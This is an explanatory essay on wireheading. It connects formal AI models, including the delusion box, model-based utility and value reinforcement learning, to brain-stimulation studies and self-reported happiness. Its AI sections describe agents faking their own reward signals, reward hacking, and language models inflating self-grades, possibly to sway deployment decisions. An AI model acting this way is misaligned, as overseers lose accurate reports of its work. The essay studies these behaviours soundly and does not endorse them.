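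A reverse implant would fill a woman's days with delightful feelings but give her a fixed belief that she was miserable. Someone who stops the regress at belief should say that her life was going badly, while a strict hedonist should say that it was going very well. Many people would hesitate to agree with the hedonist, even if they would never accept an implant that gave them only the belief that they were happy. The hedonist can reply that they are imagining the distress that a belief in one's own misery would normally cause, which this woman, by stipulation, does not feel.

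## Models of agents that can alter their own measure of success

It is hard to judge the reverse implant without imagining the misery the woman is supposed not to feel. A formal model avoids this difficulty because whoever writes it states exactly what the agent values and then works out what the agent would do. We can't learn from such a model what is good for a person, but we can see how much an agent's behavior depends on whether it values an indicator or the thing indicated.

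A *reward* is a number that an agent receives after each action, like points in a game. A *reinforcement-learning* agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with a utility function calculates these numbers itself and chooses the action with the highest expected number.

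### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask what a very intelligent agent would do if it could edit its own observations. They model their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run AIXI, but it helps researchers work out what an agent with unlimited intelligence would do with a given utility function.

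In one model, every observation passes through a *delusion box* before reaching the agent. The box runs a program that at first leaves observations unchanged, but with each action the agent can replace it with a program of its own. If the environment produces a reward of 0.2, for example, the box can change it to 1 before the agent receives it.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ mainly in their utility functions:

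- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward. It sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent values correct forecasts of its next observation. It has the box show something easy to predict.
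- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many possible worlds as they can. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from a picture that it drew itself.

The goal-seeking agent's behavior is surprising because the agent has a goal beyond getting reward. Ring and Orseau define that goal in terms of what the agent observes, so it can meet the goal by changing its observations. Similarly, an agent whose goal was to see a thermometer that reads 20 degrees could achieve it without warming anything.

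They compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user who can still reason and learn about the world. The agent needs to fake only the reward, not the rest of each observation. This matters when the environment can also damage the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue, the best strategy for a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it will get full reward for as long as its code stays intact. Unlike Niven's Owen Jennison, who starved in his armchair with a supermarket downstairs, an ideal agent would have phoned for food.

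### When the box is the better bet

The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent reduces to one inequality. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reports that the agent compares two options, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it didn't use the box.

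- Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't.
- Not using the box is worth at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The agent gets *r* if the box exists, and the formula generously allows it the full reward of 1 if the box doesn't.

The agent is therefore sure to prefer the box when *P* > *rP* + 1 − *P*, which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

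If *r* is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If the agent is 80 per cent sure that there is a box, using it is worth at least 0.8, and not using it is worth at most 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent is only 60 per cent sure, the two limits are 0.6 and 0.76, and the inequality doesn't show which option is better. The agent might still prefer the box, because the limit for not using it assumes a reward of 1 if there is no box, and an agent that averages 0.6 in one world has no special reason to expect 1 in another.

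Making honest work more rewarding raises the threshold, to about 0.91 at *r* = 0.9. But the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work earns full reward, and Hibbard notes that the agent can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

A goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose actually reaching the goal takes 10 steps and the box can fake success in 3. Actually reaching the goal is then worth at most 1/1,024, while the box is worth at least *P*/8, so the agent prefers the box if *P*, the probability it assigns to the box existing, is greater than 1/128, or about 0.8%.

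Hibbard remarks that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Anyone can check the inequality by hand, but the assumption that the agent has explored enough to treat the box as a real option is more doubtful. The general idea is older than the inequality, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued, according to the entry *Delusion Box*, that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

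The knowledge-seeking agent shows that a very intelligent agent need not delude itself, but this agent's only goal is to learn. Hibbard wanted a solution for agents with ordinary tasks.

### Judging by the present goal

In his solution, the agent first uses its whole history of actions and observations to build a model of the world, then applies its utility function to that model. It uses its observations only as evidence about the world.

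Hibbard's example is his dogs, whose happiness he cares about. As he writes, he can't see or hear them, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A video of contented dogs would not satisfy him if he knew it was only a video. He can watch a film without harm because it changes his picture of a make-believe world without changing his picture of the real one.

He then proves that one toy agent won't use the box. Its world consists of three switches, each on or off. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The switches follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1 per cent chance of going the wrong way at each step. The agent can replace what it sees with anything it likes, but it would then miss the occasional break in the pattern. Its own model predicts that its guesses would get worse, so it keeps looking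 at the real switches.

This proof covers a single example, as Hibbard acknowledges, and the agent avoids the box partly because of an incidental feature of that example. If the pattern never broke, the agent could learn it once and would then have no reason either to delude itself or to keep observing the world.

Hibbard (2013) applies the same idea to himself in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife. That would be bad for things he cares about now, whether or not he would mind as an addict.

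Tomasik describes the contrast in terms of timing. Suppose two agents could each rewrite their own code so that it always reported the highest possible reward. One judges the change by the reward it would see after making it, and goes ahead. The other judges the change beforehand, using its current beliefs and utility function, and refuses because it predicts that it would stop working on what it now cares about.

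This lets Tomasik say which agents would fake their signals. Very simple agents don't know how to, though they may do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. Clever agents that care about the outside world would refuse, as the second agent did. The worrying agents are clever enough to fake the signal and value only the signal. Tomasik is unsure of all this, and says he has heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves.

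He adds that people usually can't fake their beliefs by an effort of will. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that she is relaxing on a beach. But she could change her beliefs indirectly, such as by joining a cult because she expects its members to convince her. The hypnotist offers a similar indirect route, but someone who judges by her present goal decides whether to be hypnotized before the hypnosis starts, just as Nozick's customer decides from outside the tank.

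### Thermometers in liquid nitrogen

An agent that judges actions by its present goal protects that goal, whatever it is. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler imagines a superintelligent machine whose makers want it to cool the planet. They give it access to a range of thermometers and tell it to minimise the readings. It may find that the best way is to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen.

Stuart Armstrong defined wireheading using an example of barometers under small domes, but Tyler's thermometer example better shows what is missing from the proposed remedy. Tyler's machine hasn't changed its goal or deceived itself. It may have an excellent model of the world, in which the planet is still warm and the thermometers are very cold. The plan to cool the thermometers does very well when judged by the machine's present goal, because its makers gave it a goal about readings when they meant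 one about temperature.

Tyler sets two conditions for avoiding wireheading. An agent must judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and those goals must accurately represent the state its makers want. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in the second condition. A machine with a goal about temperature, for example, would need to understand what temperature is and how thermometers measure it. A similar problem arises for a machine that has to find prime numbers and keeps count of its successes, since it could increase the count without finding more primes.

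He doubts that barriers would help. Designers who block a superintelligent machine's access to its own utility function become an obstacle to what it wants most. If they instead make it feel revulsion at the thought of altering its goals, it has a reason to hire somebody else to alter them.

### Learning what the goal is

Designers might avoid some of these mistakes if they didn't have to write down the goal. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes *value learners*, agents that begin without knowing their utility function. Their designers specify what counts as evidence about the function, and the agents try to learn it and maximise it.

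An agent of this kind can't simply go by its present goal. The post *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and must judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. If it instead averaged its present guesses about what you wanted, it would have no reason to find out. Using the later utility function looks like the mistake that Tomasik warned against, of letting an action choose the standard by which the agent judges it. The post answers that the agent's rules for weighing evidence fix in advance which observations may change the utility function, so physical tampering doesn't count as learning.

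People need some flexibility of this kind too. A student who has never cared for music may take it up because she suspects she will come to value it. If she judged strictly by what she values now, she might never go to a concert. She can welcome changes to her goals that come from learning something and still refuse changes that come from a hypnotist.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out that some value learners, which are agents that learn their goal from evidence, would have a reason to alter their observations so that the evidence pointed to a goal that was easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter want an agent that people can train with rewards but that doesn't value reward for its own sake.

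Everitt and Hutter use chess as their running example. Suppose a reward agent gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will make its sensors report a 1. A utility agent would want a winning position on the board. In a footnote, they compare this to Nozick's experience machine, which a reward agent would enter and a utility agent would not. But somebody has to write the utility agent's goal, and they think this may be very difficult for a goal as vague as "make humans happy".

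Their agent treats reward as evidence about the true utility function. This alone achieves nothing, since they show that it would value every action exactly as an ordinary reward agent does. They therefore add a rule. For each state that an action might lead to, the agent makes two forecasts:

- *B*, the reward it expects to observe in that state;
- *C*, the reward it thinks the state deserves, given its beliefs about the true utility function.

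It may take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state to which the action could lead.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain position deserves a 1. If it leaves its sensor alone, it also expects a 50 per cent chance of observing a 1, so the rule allows it to move there. If it rigged the sensor on the way, it would be certain to observe a 1, but the position would be no more likely to deserve it. The two forecasts would then differ, so the rule forbids the move.

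Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*),

where the sum runs over every state *s* and every candidate utility function *u*. In words, the agent multiplies the chance of reaching a state by the probability of a utility function and by the value which that function gives the state, and then adds up the results. The observed reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by faking it. It can still learn from rewards. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should. An agent that deludes itself is like someone who decides to look and holds a picture of milk in front of her eyes.

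Their main proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. They also leave open how designers can reliably give the agent beliefs about utility functions that agree with its forecasts when there has been no tampering.

A person could follow the same rule. Suppose a woman thinks that an evening with friends has a 70 per cent chance of making her happy, and that she is equally likely to come home judging that it did. The forecasts agree, so she can go. If she visits the hypnotist, she is certain to judge that she is happy, but she thinks she is quite unlikely to be, so the rule forbids the visit. She can apply the rule only because she distinguishes being happy from judging that she is. If someone thinks happiness is just the judgement, the two forecasts always agree, and the rule permits the visit.

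### An agent with the goal "be happy"

Suppose the friend with 20 units to use on a woman is an artificial agent with an accurate model of her. It predicts that real help would raise her feelings, belief and report to 8, a hypnotist would raise only her belief, to 10, and a bribe would raise only her report, to 10. Its makers have told it to make her happy, and it judges each plan by its current goal.

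If "happy" refers to her feelings, the agent chooses real help. It won't pay for a better report, because it predicts that the report would no longer match how she felt. But if "happy" refers to her belief, the agent hires the hypnotist, and if it refers to her report, the agent pays the bribe. In each case the agent pursues its goal and understands her condition correctly. Judging by present goals therefore rules out substituting the next level's indicator once someone has specified the goal's level, but it doesn't help choose that level.

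Giving the agent a better model of the world doesn't settle this either. Hibbard's method requires a description of the goal that matches something in the agent's learned model, and he includes human happiness among the things it might pick out. In his toy example, the description was "the switch that the agent doesn't observe", which he notes would fail if there were no such switch or more than one. A description of happiness can also have more than one match. Someone who sees only a woman's answers on a questionnaire can infer that they have a hidden cause, but they depend on both her feelings and her belief about whether she is happy. The belief affects the answers more directly and predicts them better, so a description such as "whatever normally makes her say she is happy" could easily pick out the belief.

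An agent that learns its goal from people can also change those people. The preface to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) calls this "corrupting the reward generator". Hibbard proposes that an AI evaluate outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at a different time. The agent would then judge the life that the hypnotist had in store for the woman by whether she would approve of it as she is now, so it couldn't win her approval by altering her first.

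Like Sumner's requirement of autonomy, this protects her from the hypnotist if she now cares about how she will really feel. But if she only wants to think well of her life, her present self will approve, because the hypnotist offers her that. Unlike Sumner's requirement, this would also preserve any low standards that a hard life had already given her.

The same method gives different results for people who want different things. Tomasik writes a parent's utility function as her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children, with further terms for other relatives and friends. He imagines a version of the experience machine that would make her believe that she and everyone she loves were perfectly happy. Judging by her present goals, she refuses, because the machine would satisfy only the first term and would leave her children without a mother. Someone whose utility function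 contained only the first term would have no such reason to refuse, provided the machine gave her real pleasure. Hedonists and Nozick disagree about whether to accept pleasure from a machine, and judging by present goals does not settle that disagreement.

### Whose standard makes it a fault?

A philosophical objection to all these remedies is that there is no fault to correct. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that a reinforcement-learning agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, for whom the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. In Roff's view, an agent that finds a way to collect reward without doing its task, which AI researchers call *reward hacking*, has done nothing wrong by its own standard, because it was instructed to maximise reward. The hack is a fault only by the standard of some other goal, such as what the designer wanted.

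She compares it to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham's remark that the simple game of pushpin is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. If we object to a man who plays pushpin and ignores his children, she argues, it is because we think he should be with them. She gives the same answer to Ring and Orseau, who call the delusion box undesirable because its users no longer maximise their utility in the "true" environment. The agent, she says, may find nothing rewarding there.

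She is right about the pure reward agent, and Ring and Orseau would agree, since they say that from the agent's perspective "it is just doing its job". They object on behalf of the designers. But a hack can also be a fault by the agent's own standards. If a machine really has the goal of cooling the planet and damages its thermometers by mistake, it has failed by its own goal. When Hibbard refuses to become an addict, he is applying his own standards, not his wife's or a philosopher's.

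Her point also has less force against the second reading of wireheading, in which happiness is the goal and the belief or report is the indicator. Bentham's pushpin player does enjoy the game, so anyone who thinks he should do something better with his life has to appeal to a value other than pleasure. But if a man only *believes* he is enjoying pushpin and feels nothing, a hedonist can call this a failure by appealing to pleasure alone.

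It is unclear whether reward in these models corresponds to pleasure in people. In a talk on what the reward function might correspond to in us, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands. Reward should be simple enough to be an inborn signal from which we learn, but also something of basic value, which we try to achieve. The signal we learn from may not be what we try to achieve. A child may learn to like a vegetable because of some signal in her brain when she eats it, and afterwards want the vegetable without ever having wanted the signal. If people are like this, an inborn signal has shaped their goals without becoming one of them, and we can't infer what people would do from Ring and Orseau's result, which is about an agent that plans to get as much reward as possible.

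### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting, whose formal conditions for wireheading were compared earlier to inflated reports of happiness, also tested language models. In their experiment, reward is only a learning signal. After each answer, training adjusts the model to make answers with above-average reward more likely. The model needs no plan for getting reward and no concept of reward.

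Their proof is simpler than Ring and Orseau's because they assume that the agent can always reach the measuring device, so there is no *P* to estimate. Rewards can't exceed 1, and an agent that always sets its own reward to 1 gets that maximum every round. If honest work earns at most 0.8 on average, an agent that works honestly for one round loses at least 0.2 on average. It can't make up the loss later, because it could have received 1 in every later round anyway.

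For the experiment, they trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

- In the *control* condition, the model answers and its reward is an outside score for the answer.
- In the *honest* condition, the model answers and then grades its own answer, but the reward is still the outside score.
- In the *self-grade* condition, the model does the same two things, and its own grade is the reward.

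The last two conditions used the same instructions, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward, not from the model grading itself. The three tasks were classifying a film review as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

The effect was clearest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, while the outside score for its summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-grade minus the average outside score, was about 0.92 for summaries in the self-grade condition but only about 0.20 for film reviews. A model can inflate its grades and still do the work, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got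 about 75 per cent of its answers right.

The fall in quality is not surprising, because training in the self-grade condition rewards a good summary no more than a bad one with the same grade. In the honest condition, where the grade had no effect on reward, the models showed little inflation or graded themselves too low on arithmetic and film reviews, but inflation on summaries was still about 0.55. By this measure, the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries in the self-grade condition.

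Some of that 0.55 may come from the outside score. Africa and Ting graded summaries with ROUGE, which counts how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. If Llama's summaries deserved more than 0.20, its grades were less inflated than they look. With single-digit sums there is no such doubt. A person's rating of her own happiness is more like a summary than a sum in this respect, because the researcher has no answer sheet to compare it with. (The models were rating their answers, though, and not any feelings of their own.)

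Africa and Ting are cautious about generalizing their results, because they tested only two models of seven to eight billion parameters on three tasks, and the models could cheat only by writing down a higher number. Much larger models might not cheat, or might do it less obviously. Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation in these tests, but they warn that it may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could have other reasons to grade itself generously. For example, people might use its grades to decide whether to deploy it.

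## Brain stimulation: what animals and patients did and reported

In a formal model, reward is whatever number the designer chooses. Since the 1950s, experimenters have given rats, and later hospital patients, a button that rewards them by sending a current into the brain. We can't learn what they felt from a definition of reward, so we have to judge from what they did and, in the patients' case, what they said.

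### Rats that worked for a current

The psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University in Montreal, had set out to study an area of the brain that controls sleep. He put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and gave it quarter-second shocks. This first rat had no button for shocking itself, but Olds noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last shock.

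In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then tested rats that could switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. Four of the rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's school revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, these four spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time pressing the lever when it delivered current and 6 to 21 per cent when it didn't.

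Rats also press levers for reasons other than brain stimulation. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) counted about 25 steps in the first hour on a pedal that delivered no current, because rats stepped on it whenever they looked out of the box. The rate then fell to five or fewer an hour. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour.

Olds found a large region with very different effects at different points, rather than the single "pleasure centre" that popular accounts often mention. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 points, avoided it at 11, and did neither at the other 29. Pressing rates ranged from about 200 an hour at the front of the forebrain to 7,000 at one site in the midbrain.

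To test whether the rats sought the current or pressed only from some compulsion in a small box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' average time on each day's first run, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. In another experiment, a rat got three pulses at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks to get the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured to get food.

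The rats remembered where the current was and endured a lot to get it, which an involuntary twitch of the paw couldn't explain. So they wanted it in any ordinary sense of the word, but it's harder to say whether they enjoyed it.

### Did the rats starve?

When Olds tested rats for 48 hours, one with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to have had enough much sooner. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever all day. These results differ from the best-known version of the story, in which a rat presses the lever until it dies of hunger or exhaustion.

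Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave a single rat continuous access to brain stimulation for 20 days. The rat averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the test. But it must have paused to drink, since a rat can't live for 20 days without water.

Rats also do not always want as much current as they can get. In an experiment by Stein and Ray, pressing either of two levers delivered the same brief pulses, but one lever also raised the current a little and the other lowered it. Two rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow limits for hours, according to Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*.

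The story about starvation does have a basis. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave 16 rats a choice between current and water, and later between current and food, for half an hour a day. Each session was a rat's only chance that day to drink or eat. Eight rats almost completely ignored the water, and the same eight later ignored the food. The other eight kept pressing for both.

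Seven of the eight rats that deprived themselves had an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in a nearby part of the midbrain. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. After each four-day contest, the experimenters switched off the current, and the rats went back to working for water or food. So some rats will neglect food for a current, but this depends on where the electrode is, and the short sessions made the choice unusually stark.

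An earlier researcher had suggested that the current made such rats feel full. Rossi and Stutz tested this by recording when each rat stimulated itself and later delivering the same pattern of current to its brain while only the food lever worked. The rats pressed for food at least as much as they had without the current. Since they had not lost their appetite, they had apparently passed up food because they preferred the current.

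This experiment measures preference. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, describes how psychologists came to equate reinforcement with reward, and reward with pleasure. A current reinforces pressing if it makes the rat press more often, which anyone can check by counting presses. To infer from the count that the rat feels pleasure, we must also assume that animals press more for what they enjoy more.

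### Heath's patients

People, unlike rats, can report how the current feels. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, put electrodes into the brains of patients, most of them from the "back wards" of the state mental hospitals, according to an article by John Horgan that the Genetic Literacy Project republished. He left the electrodes in place for a few days at first and later for years.

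Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate their own brains. He concludes that people will press a button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado gives the example of a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. The man carried a small stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks, and a counter recorded how often he used each one. He most often used a button that stimulated his septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious.

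The man therefore had at least three possible reasons to press. The feeling was pleasant, he hoped for an orgasm that didn't come, and the current greatly relieved his narcolepsy. We can't tell from the number of presses how much each reason contributed. If we had only that number, we would probably attribute all the presses to pleasure.

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with temporal lobe epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. Moan and Heath's 1972 paper, *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, says that stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, based on both his reports and their observations. In one three-hour session, he stimulated himself some 1,500 times, or about once every seven seconds. A passage from the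 paper, quoted on the web page *Robert Heath*, says that he felt "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and protested vigorously when he was disconnected.

Of the early cases, B-19's is the best evidence that a wirehead can have real pleasure, because what he did and what he said agree. But he had reasons to sound enthusiastic, since he was reporting to people who wanted the treatment to work and who could take the button away. His doctors also had reasons to describe him as enthusiastic, because they planned to use his good mood to change his sexual orientation.

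To that end, they showed him a pornographic film while they stimulated his brain, and then hired a 21-year-old sex worker to have sex with him, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School's controversial history of gay conversion therapy*. Heath maintained that the man remained heterosexual afterwards and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. Even if the affair took place, it would not show whom he desired.

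Trying to "cure" B-19's homosexuality was wrong, whatever he felt when he pressed the button. Homosexuality is not an illness, although Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* notes that the American Psychiatric Association's manual still listed it as a "sexual deviation" in its 1968 edition. B-19 was also suicidal and in hospital, so he was in a poor position to refuse.

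Heath's other work had equally serious faults. His team put electrodes into 19 people with schizophrenia and claimed that 13 had improved, but the study lacked an adequate control group. Two patients died of brain abscesses after the operation, according to The New York Review of Books. *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (proto.life, 2018) reports that Heath tested LSD and bulbocapnine, a supposed brainwashing drug, on African-American prisoners without their knowledge. He tested bulbocapnine for the CIA and denied for decades that he had given it to a prisoner, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people's brains*.

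Baumeister (2000) notes in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that for almost twenty years, nearly all accounts of the Tulane research were full of praise. Sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The early praise is not reliable evidence of what Heath's patients experienced.

### A patient who wanted her stimulator taken away

In 1986, Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman who could adjust the current to an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively, though without B-19's euphoria.

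Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes details of one woman's use of a brain stimulator. At the worst times, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. During two years of compulsive use, she also had anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, had bouts of drinking too much water, and was almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

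Her life was plainly going badly, judging by her circumstances. It is harder to tell how happy she felt. The erotic sensations may have been pleasant, as they usually are, but she was also anxious, and someone who felt only pleasure would be unlikely to beg for it to end. Her requests also conflict, and if her behaviour at the dial shows what she wanted, her pleas to her family show that she wanted something else as well.

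Portenoy and colleagues conclude that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One case is enough to show that addiction can happen, but not how often it does. Doctors publish such cases because they are unusual, and seldom write about patients who use their stimulators sensibly. The case also can't show how much of her anxiety came from the current, since nobody could compare her with a similar woman who didn't have the device.

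Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012) discuss another patient with deep brain stimulation, who asked for a higher setting to feel happier. This patient gave a motive, so we don't have to guess at one from a count of presses. A hedonist would see nothing wrong with the aim and would ask about side effects. Someone who thinks happiness should be a response to how one's life is going would object even if there were no side effects.

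A patient who asks for a higher setting is only predicting how it will feel, and might want it without feeling any happier on it. A doctor could check by changing the setting several times without telling the patient which one was on, and asking the patient to rate their happiness each time. This would separate the effect of the current from the effect of expecting it to work, though the doctor would still be relying on the patient's reports.

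### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues at the University of Michigan separated wanting from liking in experiments on rats. *Are wireheads happy?*, by the writer Scott Alexander, describes one Michigan study in which experimenters measured how much rats liked a favourite food by counting how often they licked their lips. When the experimenters knocked out one brain circuit, the rats ate just as much but stopped licking their lips. When they knocked out another, the rats seemed to enjoy the food as much as before but showed little interest in looking for it.

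In Alexander's account, wanting depends mainly on dopamine, and liking on the brain's own opioids. According to an explanation he quotes, wanting is easier to produce because any of several brain pathways can create desire, while the brain has to activate different opioid sites together to make something more enjoyable. If so, experimenters who look for sites by checking where rats press the lever will probably find more wanting than liking, because pressing is a sign of wanting.

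If eating and lip-licking can vary independently, they can't both be accurate measures of a rat's pleasure, and people had been treating eating as though it were one. This reasoning doesn't require licking to be a perfect sign of pleasure. Licking is behaviour too, and a sceptic might say that a rat could do it without feeling anything, since we can't observe the rat's pleasure directly.

Alexander gives two examples from his own life. After he eats one Pringle, his desire for a second rises sharply, although he doesn't think they taste any better than before. When he tried to write a novel, he enjoyed every second of the writing but never got past the second chapter, because he couldn't make himself sit down and start. An observer judging by his behaviour would wrongly conclude that he liked crisps more than writing.

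The early experiments with the maze, the electrified grid and the ignored food all measure how hard a rat will work for the current, so they are evidence that it wants the current, but they don't show whether it likes it. Olds also reported that a rewarding current at one site made a rat eat almost 50 per cent more. He didn't find this puzzling, since a stimulus that leads to sex can also be rewarding, but it suggests that a current can be rewarding while it arouses a desire instead of satisfying one.

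The current fed a desire in Delgado's patient with narcolepsy without ever satisfying it, but he also said that the stimulation felt good. The woman with the thalamic electrode may have felt some pleasure and much more wanting. B-19 reported euphoria, and if we believe him, the current gave him liking as well. Pressing a button may therefore show wanting without pleasure, so we can't assume that wireheads are blissful, but it would also be a mistake to conclude that they feel nothing.

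### What the thought experiment needs

J. J. C. Smart could stipulate that his electrode operator was enjoying himself, but the experiments with rats gave him no reason to expect it. They had shown only that a man with such a switch might be unable to stop pressing it.

Alexander thinks much of economics rests on the same assumption. Many economists hold that people's choices reveal what they prefer, whatever they say. He recalls an argument about a poll in which two out of three New Yorkers said they would rather live somewhere else. The argument was that they could have moved and hadn't, so two out of three New Yorkers lie to pollsters. By the same reasoning, someone who works overtime to buy an iPhone and never sees his family must value the iPhone more than his family. Alexander replies that the man may enjoy his family more but feel more driven to work and buy things. What the man says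 about his values could then be true, even though his behaviour suggests otherwise.

A reader objected that Alexander was using "utility" in two senses. In decision theory, a utility function represents a person's preferences, while for many utilitarians utility is pleasure or whatever else is good. Experiments on wanting and liking undermine only the assumption that the two are the same. Alexander accepted the objection, and it makes his point clearer. If we want to give people what is good for them and think that pleasure is good, we can't find out what to give them just by watching what they choose.

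These findings don't refute the hedonist who would accept the experience machine, because she can ask for an electrode that acts on liking. Alexander recognizes this and remarks that someone who goes too far in that direction risks another kind of wireheading, with the probe merely in a different part of the brain. The research gives her a practical reason to choose her implant carefully, but it doesn't show whether pleasure from an implant is worth having.

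It also isn't obvious that liking should always take priority over wanting. Another reader said that a life designed for happiness, with plenty of long walks and few stressful goals, sounded dull, and that they would rather have what they wanted than what would make them happy. A desire theorist could agree, but would have to say which desires count, since the woman who begged her family to hide the stimulator wanted opposite things at different times.

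### Pressing, saying and feeling

We might call a wirehead happy because he keeps pressing the button, because he says he is happy, or because he feels happy. Suppose a clinic offers two implants. People with the first implant press the button 500 times an hour and rate their feelings at 5 out of 10. People with the second press it ten times an hour and rate their feelings at 9. A benefactor who judges happiness by counting presses will pay for the first implant, but if the ratings are accurate, the second makes people happier.

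Pressing is a sign that observers use, along with a person's report, to judge her feelings. It isn't one of the four levels from the beginning of the argument. Either sign can mislead. The narcoleptic man's score overstated his pleasure, or at least left out his other reasons for pressing. A report can be wrong because the patient wants to please the doctor or is mistaken about her own feelings. If the two signs disagree, at least one is misleading. Agreement, as in B-19's case, is better evidence, but both signs could still be misleading if the same doctors control the button and write down the answers.

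The difference between wanting and liking also makes step 5 of the argument, that someone could produce the belief without the happiness, less far-fetched. Until now, that step has relied on a hypnotist or an imaginary implant. But people often judge their feelings partly by what they do, so a woman who can't leave a button alone might reasonably conclude that she loves it. If the current acted only on wanting, she would be mistaken, but each new press would seem to confirm her belief. No case report shows that this has happened, and the woman with the thalamic electrode, who begged her family to limit her access, seems to have drawn a different conclusion.

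## Studies of self-reported happiness

Most people who report their happiness to researchers have much less at stake than B-19, who reported his euphoria to doctors who could take the button away. In a survey, people rate how happy they are, or how satisfied they are with their lives, by picking one of three answers or a number from 0 to 10. Researchers and governments collect these answers in very large numbers. The answers belong to the fourth level, the report, and most of those who collect them want them only as a sign of something else.

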